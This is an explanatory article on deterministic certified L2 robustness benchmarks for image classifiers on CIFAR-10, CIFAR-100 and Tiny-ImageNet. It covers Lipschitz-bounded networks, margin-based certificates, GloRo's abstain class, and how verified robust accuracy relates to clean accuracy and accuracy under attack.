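# Deterministic certified robustness at a fixed L2 radius on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet: what the standard benchmarks measure

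## What the benchmark is and the ideas it rests on

An image classifier gives a picture one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. A change too faint for a person to notice can make the classifier return a different label. Some researchers therefore build classifiers that come with a certificate, which is a proof that no change to a given picture, up to a stated size, alters its label. A certificate is deterministic if it has no chance of being wrong, provided the mathematics and computation are right.

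Papers compare such classifiers on three public collections of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The main result is the percentage of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate that covers changes up to a standard size. This percentage is called verified robust accuracy (VRA), though many papers call it "certified robust accuracy" or "certified accuracy".

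### Perturbations and the L2 ball

An adversarial example is an altered input that looks like the original to a person but that a classifier gets wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the networks that dominate this benchmark, traces the discovery of such inputs to two groups working independently. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by adding a calculated change to its input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. These changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a test with random noise can easily miss them.

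The added change is the perturbation, and its size needs a definition. A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, and the benchmark scales them to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, added to the first entry by entry. Its L2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

A perturbation that changes three numbers by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 and leaves the rest unchanged has an L2 length of √0.09, which is 0.3. Much of the wider literature instead uses the L-infinity norm, which is the size of the largest change, here 0.2. The two scales are easy to confuse. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and shifting each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity size of about 0.03 but an L2 length of about 1.74.

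A classifier is robust at an image x, for a radius ε (epsilon), if it returns the same label for every point within L2 distance ε of x. These points form a ball around x. Researchers pick ε small enough that the true label should not change inside the ball, so if the classifier labels x correctly, any different prediction inside the ball counts as an error. The ball contains infinitely many points in thousands of dimensions, so no finite number of trials can cover them.

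### Why testing by attack was not enough

One obvious way to measure a classifier's robustness is to attack it. A typical attack starts at or near the test image, finds the small step that would most increase the classifier's error, takes it, and moves back to the edge of the ball if the step went outside. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The share of images that the classifier still labels correctly afterwards is its accuracy under attack. This number can only overstate robustness, because the attack may miss a misclassified point that exists inside the ball.

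This happened often. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences without certificates from ICLR 2018. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, the slope an attack uses to choose which way to step. Some inserted an operation with no usable slope, and others added randomness or made the computation so deep that the slope vanished or exploded. Adversarial examples still existed, and attacks built to get round these obstacles broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

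Better testing did not solve this problem. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the defence in question, yet *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences it examined. A later example is the defence "ensemble everything everywhere", which kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under a standard battery of attacks at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) used existing techniques to reduce those figures to 11% and 14% on a sample of 100 test images.

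They later had to correct their own report because a bug in the first version had let the attack use perturbations ten times larger than the rules allowed, which made the defence look even weaker than it was. Attack results can overstate or understate a defence's robustness, and Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (*Evaluating the Evaluators*, 2025) blame much of this unreliability on mismatched models, unverified code and uneven computing budgets.

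Attacks are still useful. Zhang and colleagues say that uncertified defences all end up broken, except for adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives a fair reason for preferring attacks, which is that certified figures often fall well below a model's true robustness, especially if the model was not trained with certification in mind, while attack figures usually come closer. The argument for certificates is that, if the proof and the code are sound, a certified score may be too low but no attack can lower it. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to discredit a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack works. A certificate shows this for one image and one radius.

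Certificates are hard to obtain because checking an ordinary network exactly is NP-complete, which in practice rules it out for networks of useful size. For perturbations measured in L2, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two families of methods as the current leaders. One is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the majority vote with a small stated chance of error. The other limits how sensitive the network can be to changes in its input, and it supplies nearly all the entries in this benchmark.

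### The Lipschitz constant and the margin

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is K, then for any two inputs x and x′

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

so moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1 times K.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes only cats from dogs. It subtracts the dog score from the cat score and predicts "cat" if the difference is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The size of the difference is the margin, the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up. Suppose the difference is 0.3 for some photograph, and the function computing it has a Lipschitz constant of 1, meaning its output changes by no more than its input does. The input must then move by at least 0.3 for the difference to reach zero and the prediction to change. Every image closer than that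 to the photograph is therefore also classified as "cat", so there is no need to test them individually. The photograph passes at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and at 72/255 (0.28), but not at 108/255 (0.42).

If K were 100, the same margin would guarantee a radius of only 0.003. For two classes, the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by K. With more classes, the argument uses the gap between the top two scores and one extra constant. The guarantee is a lower bound because the score may well fall more slowly than the worst case allows, and the nearest image labelled dog would then be more than 0.3 away.

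Networks built from the usual linear layers and simple activations have a Lipschitz constant too, but nobody knows its value, and the simple way of bounding it gives an enormous number. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that when one function feeds into another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2 therefore give a bound of 2²⁰, about a million. The certified radius is divided by this bound, which makes it too small to be useful.

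A large margin does not show that a classifier is robust unless its Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues plot the scores of two classifiers around a CIFAR-10 image. The margin of an ordinary network, a ResNet-56, starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. They certify a radius of about 0.24 for the other network, whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by design.

That second kind of model is a 1-Lipschitz network, in which two outputs are never further apart than the inputs that produced them. It uses only layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because the product of these constants bounds the constant of the whole network. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the input and preserves distances, as does reordering the input's entries. Taking absolute values can bring two inputs closer together but never push them apart. A network built from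 such layers is known to have a constant of at most 1 before training begins, and the bound continues to hold if training preserves the constraint on each layer.

One forward pass, a single run of the image through the network, is therefore enough for a certificate. The run produces the class scores, which the user needs anyway to get a label. Subtracting one score from another gives the margin, and the constant is already known. Randomized smoothing, by comparison, takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image.

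A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself make a network robust. Dividing all of a network's outputs by a known Lipschitz bound K makes it 1-Lipschitz, but this also divides the margins by K, so the certified radii do not change. The radii grow only if training widens the margin between the correct class and the others while the constraint holds, and most of the work in this field goes into doing both at once. A certificate also does not imply that the prediction is correct. If a network classifies an image of a cat as a dog, a valid certificate can guarantee that it will classify every nearby image as a dog too. The benchmark therefore counts a certified image only if the prediction is also correct.

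### A convention without an organiser

The benchmark consists of three datasets, the radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (some papers add a radius of 1), and two kinds of score. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. VRA, reported separately for each radius, is the share that the model both labels correctly and certifies at that radius.

As far as the published tables show, no organisation runs the benchmark and no server scores submitted models. The benchmark exists because successive papers use the same datasets and radii and compare their results with earlier ones. In a recent example, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a new 1-Lipschitz network. The CIFAR-10 part of its main results table lists eight earlier models, from papers published between 2021 and 2025, all at the same three radii. The figures for one of these models, LiResNet,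 are for training without extra data and come from a 2025 paper in which Lai and colleagues presented a competing model, although two of the three researchers who wrote *LipNeXt* had helped create LiResNet.

RobustBench, the project of Croce and colleagues, is an example of an organised benchmark. It has maintainers, a public leaderboard, a library of downloadable models, and entry rules that exclude types of model on which attacks are known to be unreliable. The maintainers run the standard evaluation independently of the model's builders. But they measure accuracy under attack and deliberately leave out certified figures. They also use an L2 radius of 0.5, which does not appear in the certified tables.

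Other papers report "certified accuracy" under different conventions, so their percentages are not comparable with the ones discussed here. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports it at radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, and uses a separate verification program to produce the proofs.

### One row, read aloud

The LipNeXt table contains this row for CIFAR-10: L32W2048, 256M parameters, 85.0, 73.2, 58.8, 43.3. The label L32W2048 means that the network is 32 layers deep and 2,048 channels wide. It has 256 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Hu and colleagues trained it without generated data, which are extra training images produced by a diffusion model. The last four figures are percentages of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

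The 85.0 is clean accuracy. Shown the unaltered test images, the network labels about 8,500 of them correctly and gets 1,500 wrong.

The 73.2% figure is the VRA at an L2 radius of 36/255. For about 7,320 images, the network gives the correct label with a margin large enough to prove that it gives the same label to every image within that distance of the original.

The 58.8 and 43.3 measure the same thing at twice and three times the distance, which is about 5,880 images at 72/255 and 4,330 at 108/255. Any image with a certificate at 108/255 also has one at the two smaller radii, so for a single model the figures in a row can only stay level or fall from left to right.

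The 73.2% at the smallest radius, 36/255, leaves out 26.8% of the images. Of those 26.8 points, 15.0 are images that the network gets wrong with no attacker present, and 11.8 are images that it gets right but cannot certify at that radius. Some of the uncertified images may have an adversarial example within that distance and others may have none, and the row doesn't show which. We therefore can't conclude from the row that an attacker could fool the network on 26.8% of the images.

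The ranking of the models also depends on the column. AOL Large, an older network in the same table, has a clean accuracy of 71.6% and a VRA of 64.0% at 36/255, both far below LipNeXt's. At 108/255, however, its VRA is 49.0%, the highest in that column and 5.7 points above L32W2048's.

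## From the gap between class scores to a certified radius

The cat-and-dog classifier above required tracking only the difference between two scores. A CIFAR-10 network outputs a vector f(x) of ten scores, one per class, and its builders usually know only a limit on how fast the whole vector can change as the input changes. To get a certificate, they have to turn that into a limit on how fast the gap between two scores can close.

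Suppose the score vector has a Lipschitz constant of at most L in L2. Let j be the predicted class and i any rival. A perturbation δ changes their scores by some amounts a_j and a_i, so the gap between them shrinks by at most |a_j| + |a_i|. The whole vector moves by at least √(a_j² + a_i²), because the other entries can only add to its movement, and by at most L · ‖δ‖. If two numbers have squares with a fixed total, their sum is largest when they are equal, and it is then √2 times the square root of that total. Therefore

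|a_j| + |a_i| ≤ √2 · √(a_j² + a_i²) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

In the worst case, the winning score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount. If L is 1 and the input moves by 0.1, each score can move by about 0.071, which narrows the gap by about 0.141.

The rest of the proof is short. Write M for the margin. Every rival starts at least M behind, so after the perturbation it is still at least M − √2 · L · ‖δ‖ behind. This is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

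M / (√2 · L)

and no rival can then overtake. That quotient is the certified radius. Brau and colleagues state the theorem for a whole family of norms, and in the L-infinity version a 2 replaces the √2.

The radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the gap closes at the maximum rate all the way there. Networks with this property are called signed distance classifiers, and some researchers try to build them.

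### Bounding L layer by layer

L is usually bounded by the product of the layer constants. The constant for a linear layer, such as a convolution, is its spectral norm, the greatest length that the layer's matrix can give to an input of length 1. ReLU, a common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

The product can be much too large because two layers need not stretch in the same direction. For example, if one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. But together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Layers that preserve distances in every direction avoid this overestimate, which is one reason to build a network from orthogonal matrices.

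In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with their own method, GloRo, which penalises a large Lipschitz bound. The ordinary network had a product on the order of ten million, a clean accuracy of 85.7% and a VRA at 36/255 of 0.0%. The GloRo network had a product of 15.8, a clean accuracy of 77.0% and a VRA of 58.4%.

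They also searched for pairs of inputs whose distance the GloRo network stretches as much as possible, and found a factor of 11.0. The true constant therefore lies between 11.0 and 15.8. Using 11.0 in the certificate would raise the VRA from about 58% to 64%, so the looseness of the product lowers this network's VRA by at most six points.

A tighter calculation can recover some of that loss. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use the fact that ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 parts are plain multiplications, so they merge across layers into a single matrix, and the norm of that matrix reflects cancellations like the one above. Their bound is provably never worse than the product. On a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the bound cut the average constant for a pair of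 classes from 266 to 64. At a radius of 1.58, it certified a large share of the images, while the product certified barely 1%.

But a better estimate of L does not move the decision boundary away from the images, as Brau and colleagues point out, and only training can do that.

### Three divisors for the same margin

The √2 formula treats all the scores together. Two other formulas are in use, and both divide the same gaps by a different number.

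The main text of Leino and colleagues gives each class its own constant. If K_j and K_i bound how fast the scores of classes j and i can change, then the gap between them closes at a rate of at most K_j + K_i, and the certified radius is

the smallest value, over all rivals i, of (f_j − f_i) / (K_j + K_i)

This sum formula is conservative because it adds the maximum rate at which the top class's score can fall to the maximum rate at which a rival class's score can rise, even if no single perturbation produces both.

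The pairwise formula avoids that assumption by bounding the difference f_j − f_i directly. Leino and colleagues prove in an appendix that any valid bound on this difference gives a sound certificate. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, show how to get one from the last layer. Nearly all these networks end in a linear layer that computes each score as f_i = w_i · g(x) + b_i, where g(x) is the output of everything before it and w_i is a list of weights for class i. The difference between two scores is then (w_j − w_i) · g(x) plus a constant. If g is 1-Lipschitz, this difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖w_j − w_i‖, the distance between the two weight vectors. The certified radius is

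the smallest value, over all rivals i, of (f_j − f_i) / ‖w_j − w_i‖

Suppose a network has a jointly 1-Lipschitz score vector and classifies an image correctly with a margin of 0.24. Each individual score is then also 1-Lipschitz, so the sum formula can use a Lipschitz constant of 1 for both classes. Suppose also that g is 1-Lipschitz, that the weight vectors of the top two classes are 0.8 apart, and that no other class gives a smaller quotient.

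| Formula | Divisor | Certified radius | At 36/255 (0.141) | At 72/255 (0.282) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two per-class constants | 2 | 0.12 | fails | fails |
| √2 times the joint constant | 1.414 | 0.170 | passes | fails |
| Distance between weight vectors | 0.8 | 0.30 | passes | passes |

All three certificates are sound. The true distance to the boundary is at least 0.30, and the two smaller figures are looser lower bounds on the same distance. Whether the image counts towards the VRA therefore depends on which formula the evaluator uses.

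The condition about the other classes matters because the runner-up does not always set the pairwise radius. If a third class trailed the winner by 0.30 but its weight vector were 1.2 away from the winner's, its quotient would be 0.25, and the image would fail at 72/255 because of that class.

If all three formulas start from the same bound on g, the pairwise divisor is never larger than the other two, because the distance between two vectors can't exceed the sum of their lengths or √2 times the spectral norm of the matrix that contains them. The sum is smaller than √2 · L when the two per-class constants average less than about 0.71 of L. In the worked example both constants equaled L, so the sum was larger. Fazlyab and colleagues averaged the divisors over all pairs of classes in one of their CIFAR-10 networks and got 11.3 for the pairwise formula, 18.3 for the sum and 23.4 for the √2 formula.

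Papers sometimes disagree about which formula a method uses. Fazlyab and colleagues describe GloRo as using the sum, Brau and colleagues write it with √2 · L, and Leino and colleagues themselves say that the pairwise bound can replace the sum in practice.

### Freeing the last layer

In many early 1-Lipschitz networks, the last layer was orthogonal like the others, so its weight vectors had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other. Two such vectors are √2 apart, so the pairwise formula and the √2 formula give the same radius for these networks.

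Singla and colleagues argue that this constraint makes learning harder. Because each weight vector's length is fixed, training can raise a class's score only by turning its vector. The other vectors, 99 of them on CIFAR-100, then have to turn too so that all stay perpendicular. Learning about one class therefore disturbs what the layer has learned about the others.

They first tried leaving the last layer unconstrained. The whole network was then no longer 1-Lipschitz, so M/√2 was not a valid certificate, although the pairwise formula still was. But the weight vectors often grew long in training, which increased the distances between them and shrank the certified radii. They solved this with last-layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to length 1 before computing the scores and leaves its direction free.

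The pairwise formula is still valid for such a network, but M/√2 can overstate the radius. Two vectors of length 1 can be anywhere from 0 to 2 apart, depending on the angle between them. If the angle is 120 degrees, they are 1.732 apart, and a margin of 0.24 guarantees a radius of 0.139, just short of 36/255 (about 0.141). M/√2 would give 0.170 and wrongly certify the image. The sum formula with constants of 1 is still safe, because no two such vectors are more than 2 apart, but it gives only 0.12. An evaluator could correct the √2 formula by multiplying the divisor by the last layer's spectral norm. With 100 classes, that norm can be as high as 10, if all the vectors point the same way.

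On CIFAR-100, normalisation raised the VRA of a 15-layer design at 36/255 by 4.71 points and its clean accuracy by 4.80. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the certificate, so the new formula can't fully explain the improvement. Much of the benefit must come from the freedom the layer gained in training.

### GloRo's "not certified" class

GloRo turns the certificate into part of the classifier. It adds one more entry to the score vector, for a class written ⊥ that means "not certified". With the sum formula, the score of this class is

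f_⊥(x) = the largest value, over all rivals i, of f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j) · ε

which is the highest score a rival could reach if it also received all the ground that the winner might lose. If the winner still scores higher than ⊥, no rival can overtake it within ε, and the network returns the winner's label with a certificate. Otherwise it returns ⊥.

In the worked example, the winner scores 1.00 and the runner-up 0.76. At 36/255, the sum formula adds 0.282 to the runner-up's score, so ⊥ gets 1.042 and wins. The √2 formula adds only 0.200, so ⊥ gets 0.960 and the image passes. These are the same comparisons as in the table, with scores in place of radii.

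The certificate takes this form because it simplifies training. No training image has ⊥ as its correct answer, so an ordinary classification loss penalises the network whenever it outputs ⊥. Training can reduce that penalty by widening the network's margins or by lowering its Lipschitz constants, which are part of the formula for f_⊥. Leino and colleagues got even better results with a variant of the loss that has separate terms for correct and for robust predictions.

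Lipschitz-margin training, a method from 2018, also used the global constant but added √2 · K · ε to every score except that of the true class. GloRo adds only one new score, based on the class that could most easily overtake the true one, so training doesn't penalize classes whose boundaries are far away. Leino and colleagues list 38.1% VRA on CIFAR-10 for Lipschitz-margin training and 58.4% for GloRo, though they took the first figure from the literature and treat such comparisons as rough.

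The extra class also allows a guarantee about the whole input space. No useful classifier can be robust at every point, because some points lie right next to a decision boundary. But a classifier that may return ⊥ can satisfy what Leino and colleagues call global robustness, which means that whenever two inputs are within ε of each other, they have the same label or at least one of them gets ⊥. A GloRo network built for a radius of ε/2 is globally robust in this sense. If two inputs within ε of each other both receive ordinary labels, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each. Both certificates cover that midpoint, so both labels must match the midpoint's label and therefore each other.

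Other training methods reward the certified radius more directly. Singla and colleagues observe that the standard loss stops widening margins once it is small, so they subtract a multiple of M/√2 from the loss for correctly classified images. Together with a new activation function, this raised VRA at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 by 5.81 points for one network and lowered clean accuracy by 0.29 points. Fazlyab and colleagues use a smoothed version of the pairwise radius in their loss.

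### Global and local bounds

So far L has been a global constant, which applies to every pair of inputs, including images of random noise. To certify one photograph at radius ε, we only need to know how much the network can stretch distances inside the ball of radius ε around it. This local Lipschitz constant is never larger than the global one and can be far smaller. For example, a ReLU that outputs zero throughout the ball contributes nothing to any change in the scores there.

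Local bounds take more time and memory than a global bound. The evaluator can compute a global bound once after training, but needs a new local bound for every image. Leino and colleagues timed certification of the CIFAR-10 test set at 0.4 seconds for GloRo and 5.8 seconds for BCP, a 2020 method that uses local bounds.

Leino and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that if local constants are enough to certify a two-class classifier f at radius ε on every input in a finite set S, then there is another classifier g that gives the same label to every input in S and whose global constant is enough to certify all of them at the same radius. The theorem is their answer to the many researchers who expected global bounds to be too crude to compete.

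The proof constructs g. Two inputs in S with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would lie in both certified balls and need two labels. The proof gives every point in space the label of the nearest member of S and lets d(x) be the distance from x to the resulting boundary. Every member of S is therefore more than ε from the boundary. The function g(x) is d(x)/ε on one side of the boundary and −d(x)/ε on the other. A distance can't change faster than the input moves, so g has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε. At every member of S, g has absolute value greater than 1, which is what a certificate at radius ε requires. The same construction works for more than two classes.

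So a global bound does not in principle lower the best VRA that some classifier could reach on a given dataset. But g is a lookup table that copies the label of the nearest stored example, and certifying a test set this way would require building g from the test images and their labels. The theorem does not show that training will find such a function or that it would do well on new images. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not easily produce these networks. They add that a loose layer product could fail to certify g even where g's true constant would be small enough.

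Their trained networks are some way from this ideal. In g, the local and global constants are equal everywhere. In the CIFAR-10 GloRo network, a search inside the balls around the test images found an average stretch of 3.7, while the global bound is 15.8. The search may have missed the worst pairs, so the true local constants could be higher, but a good local bound might well certify more images than the global one does.

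Training with local bounds gave BCP a VRA of 51.3% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, well below GloRo's 58.4%. Huang and colleagues did better in 2021 with a more efficient local bound. In a comparison by Fazlyab and colleagues, Huang's best network of the same size reached 60.7% on CIFAR-10 and 23.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, against 58.4% and 22.4% for GloRo. Fazlyab and colleagues then used a global bound, with their tighter calculation and the pairwise formula, and got 64.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 18.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. These results suggest that making the bound local can add a point or two, while a better global bound combined with a better loss can add more on CIFAR-10 but not help on Tiny-ImageNet.

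### Certificates from curvature

With only a Lipschitz bound, we have to assume that the gap starts closing at the worst possible rate as soon as the input moves. If we also know how steeply the gap falls at the image itself, we can use a bound on curvature, which limits how quickly that slope can change. Suppose the gap is 0.24, the slope is 0.5 and the slope can grow by at most 2 per unit of distance. Then after a distance r the gap has closed by at most 0.5r + r². This reaches 0.24 at r = 0.30, which is the certified radius. For a given gap, the certified radius is therefore larger when the region around the image is flatter, which a global Lipschitz constant can't reflect.

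Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, apply this idea to the end of a 1-Lipschitz network. They replace the last linear layer with a more expressive small network that has one hidden layer and a smooth activation, which bounds its curvature. They then certify the small network alone by solving an optimisation problem for each image. A radius R certified for the small network also holds for the whole network, because moving the image by less than R moves the small network's input by less than R.

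On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network with last-layer normalisation had a VRA of 62.8% at 36/255 and 31.4% at 108/255. With the curvature certificate, these rose to 67.0% and 38.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.4%. The new version also used a different pooling layer and training loss, so the certificate accounts for only part of the improvement.

The calculation is slow when there are many classes, so for CIFAR-100 Singla and Feizi checked only the ten highest-scoring classes. As the example with the third class showed, a class further down the ranking can have the nearest boundary. Their CIFAR-100 certificates therefore depend on the assumption that none of the other ninety classes has the nearest boundary.

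## Verified robust accuracy: the count and what it bounds

Once every test image has a certified radius, an evaluator can turn the radii into one score for the network by choosing an ε and counting. Suppose the test set has n images. Write yᵢ for the true label of image i, ŷᵢ for the network's prediction and rᵢ for the certified radius. Then

VRA(ε) = (number of images with ŷᵢ = yᵢ and rᵢ ≥ ε) / n

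The table below works this out for ten invented images.

| Image | True label | Prediction | Certified radius | Counts at 36/255 (0.141) | Counts at 72/255 (0.282) | Counts at 108/255 (0.424) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 0.52 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | dog | dog | 0.45 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | truck | truck | 0.33 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | ship | ship | 0.30 | yes | yes | no |
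| 5 | frog | frog | 0.21 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | horse | horse | 0.17 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | deer | deer | 0.09 | no | no | no |
| 8 | bird | bird | 0.02 | no | no | no |
| 9 | cat | dog | 0.35 | no | no | no |
| 10 | car | truck | 0.05 | no | no | no |

The network labels eight of the ten images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 80%. Its VRA is 60% at 36/255, 40% at 72/255 and 20% at 108/255.

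Image 7, a deer, is classified correctly, but its certified radius is only 0.09, so it is uncertified at all three radii. Image 9 is misclassified but has a valid certificate. If the count ignored correctness, image 9 would raise the score at 36/255 from 60% to 70%.

This kind of error matters once a network is in use because, as Brau and colleagues point out, the network has no access to the true label of a new photograph. A user would see that seven of these ten predictions are certified at 36/255 but could not tell that one of the seven is wrong. Neither clean accuracy nor VRA measures how often a network certifies a wrong prediction.

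### Names and small differences in definition

Papers use several names for this score, which all refer to the same count but have slightly different definitions. Leino and colleagues call it verified-robust accuracy, while Brau and colleagues and Hu and colleagues call it certified robust accuracy, or CRA. Fazlyab and colleagues call it certified accuracy, as does *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the 1-Lipschitz network BRONet. Other papers call it provable robust accuracy.

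Lai and colleagues define the radius so that it accounts for correctness. They subtract the highest score of any other class from the true class's score, and set the radius to zero if this margin is negative. Image 9 would then have a radius of 0 instead of the 0.35 in the table. This definition doesn't change the count at any positive radius. At radius zero, however, every image would satisfy rᵢ ≥ 0, whether classified correctly or not, so the score equals clean accuracy only if the condition is rᵢ > 0. Brau and colleagues use a strict inequality throughout. At positive radii, the choice of inequality affects only images whose certified radius is exactly ε, and these hardly ever occur.

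Hu and colleagues almost certainly divide by the whole test set, since they print their results beside older ones that do. Their wording could also be read as a share of the correct predictions only, which would make the score at 36/255 in the invented example six out of eight, or 75%.

Brau and colleagues also define "robust accuracy", without the word "certified", as the probability that a randomly drawn image is both classified correctly and truly robust at ε. This is the quantity researchers would like to know. It includes robustness that no one can prove, and it covers the whole distribution of images, whereas VRA counts only proven cases in a finite sample.

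Verified robust accuracy (VRA) can refer to either a deterministic or a probabilistic guarantee. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, Leino and colleagues list a VRA of 64.2% for randomized smoothing, which they mark as probabilistic, and 58.4% for their own GloRo network.

### Clean accuracy times the certified share

A correct prediction is necessary for an image to count, so VRA splits into two factors:

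VRA(ε) = clean accuracy × share of correct predictions that have a certificate at ε

In the invented example, the network classifies 80% of test images correctly and certifies 75% of those at radius 36/255, so its verified robust accuracy (VRA) is 60%. A network that classifies 60% correctly and certifies all of those would have the same VRA.

The next table does this for four CIFAR-10 rows from Hu and colleagues. Each cell gives the VRA, with the certified share of correct predictions in brackets.

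| Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 (89%) | 56.4 (79%) | 49.0 (68%) |
| LipNeXt L32W1024 | 81.5 | 71.2 (87%) | 59.2 (73%) | 45.9 (56%) |
| LipNeXt L32W2048 | 85.0 | 73.2 (86%) | 58.8 (69%) | 43.3 (51%) |
| LipNeXt L32W2048 with generated data | 88.2 | 79.2 (90%) | 68.0 (77%) | 54.9 (62%) |

At 108/255, AOL Large certifies 68% of its correct predictions and L32W2048 only 51%, a gap that more than offsets AOL Large's lower clean accuracy and gives it the lead at that radius. At 36/255 the two shares are almost equal, and L32W2048 leads because it classifies more images correctly.

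Generated data raised the VRA of L32W2048 at 108/255 by 11.6 points. Clean accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, which would have added only about 1.6 points if the certified share of correct predictions had stayed at 51%. The other 10 points came from an increase in that share.

Two networks can also have the same VRA but different accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100 at 108/255, L32W2048 and an older network, SLL X-Large, both have a VRA of 22.2%. L32W2048 gets 57.4% of the unaltered images right and certifies 39% of those, while SLL X-Large gets 47.8% right and certifies 46% of those. A user who expects no attacks would prefer L32W2048.

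The certified share is not a score to maximise by itself, because each network's share covers a different set of images, those it classifies correctly. If a weaker network classifies only the easier images correctly, and easier images tend to have larger margins, its share will be higher for that reason alone.

An extreme case is a classifier that labels every input "cat". No perturbation can change its prediction, so every image has an unlimited certified radius. One tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are cats, so the classifier has a clean accuracy of 10%, a certified share of 100% and a VRA of 10% at every radius.

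That 10% is the baseline for a CIFAR-10 score. The ordinary network that Leino and colleagues trained had a VRA of 0.0% at 36/255, below the constant classifier's. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred equally common classes, the baseline is 1%.

### Why VRA is a lower bound

For one network, one test set and one radius,

VRA ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

True robust accuracy here means the share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball of radius ε around the image. An image that counts towards VRA has a proof covering the whole ball, so it is also truly robust. A truly robust image has no misclassified point in its ball, so it survives any attack confined to that ball. An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation also counts as a failure under attack.

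Accuracy under attack can fall below the VRA only if the certificate has an error or the attack leaves the ball. Brau and colleagues describe a test of GloRo's published code in which the certifier marked 98.42% of the MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

True robust accuracy lies between VRA and accuracy under attack, but its exact value is usually unknown because exact checking is too slow for networks of this size. Together, the certificates and the attack divide the test images into four groups: those classified correctly and certified, those classified correctly until the attack changed the prediction, those misclassified from the start, and those left undecided because there is neither a proof nor a counterexample. The undecided share is exactly the difference between accuracy under attack and VRA.

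### Measured gaps

Leino et al. and Fazlyab et al. report all three figures for several CIFAR-10 networks at 36/255. Both used projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step attack described earlier. The table gives the percentage of the test set in each of the four groups, calculated from their results. CRM is the training method of Fazlyab et al. KW is a 2018 method that encloses all the network's possible outputs in a simpler shape and checks that shape. The Huang row shows the best of the 2021 networks with local bounds.

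| Network | Certified and correct | Undecided | Changed by PGD | Wrong without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 31.9 | 53.8 | 14.3 |
| KW | 50.9 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 39.9 |
| BCP | 51.3 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 34.3 |
| GloRo | 58.4 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 23.0 |
| Huang | 60.7 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 22.6 |
| CRM | 64.2 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 25.2 |

The GloRo network, for example, has an accuracy under attack of 69.2% and a VRA of 58.4%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures, a range of 10.8 points. The range is 5 to 11 points wide for the networks trained for certification. It is 31.9 points wide for the ordinary network, because the certificate does not raise the lower bound above zero.

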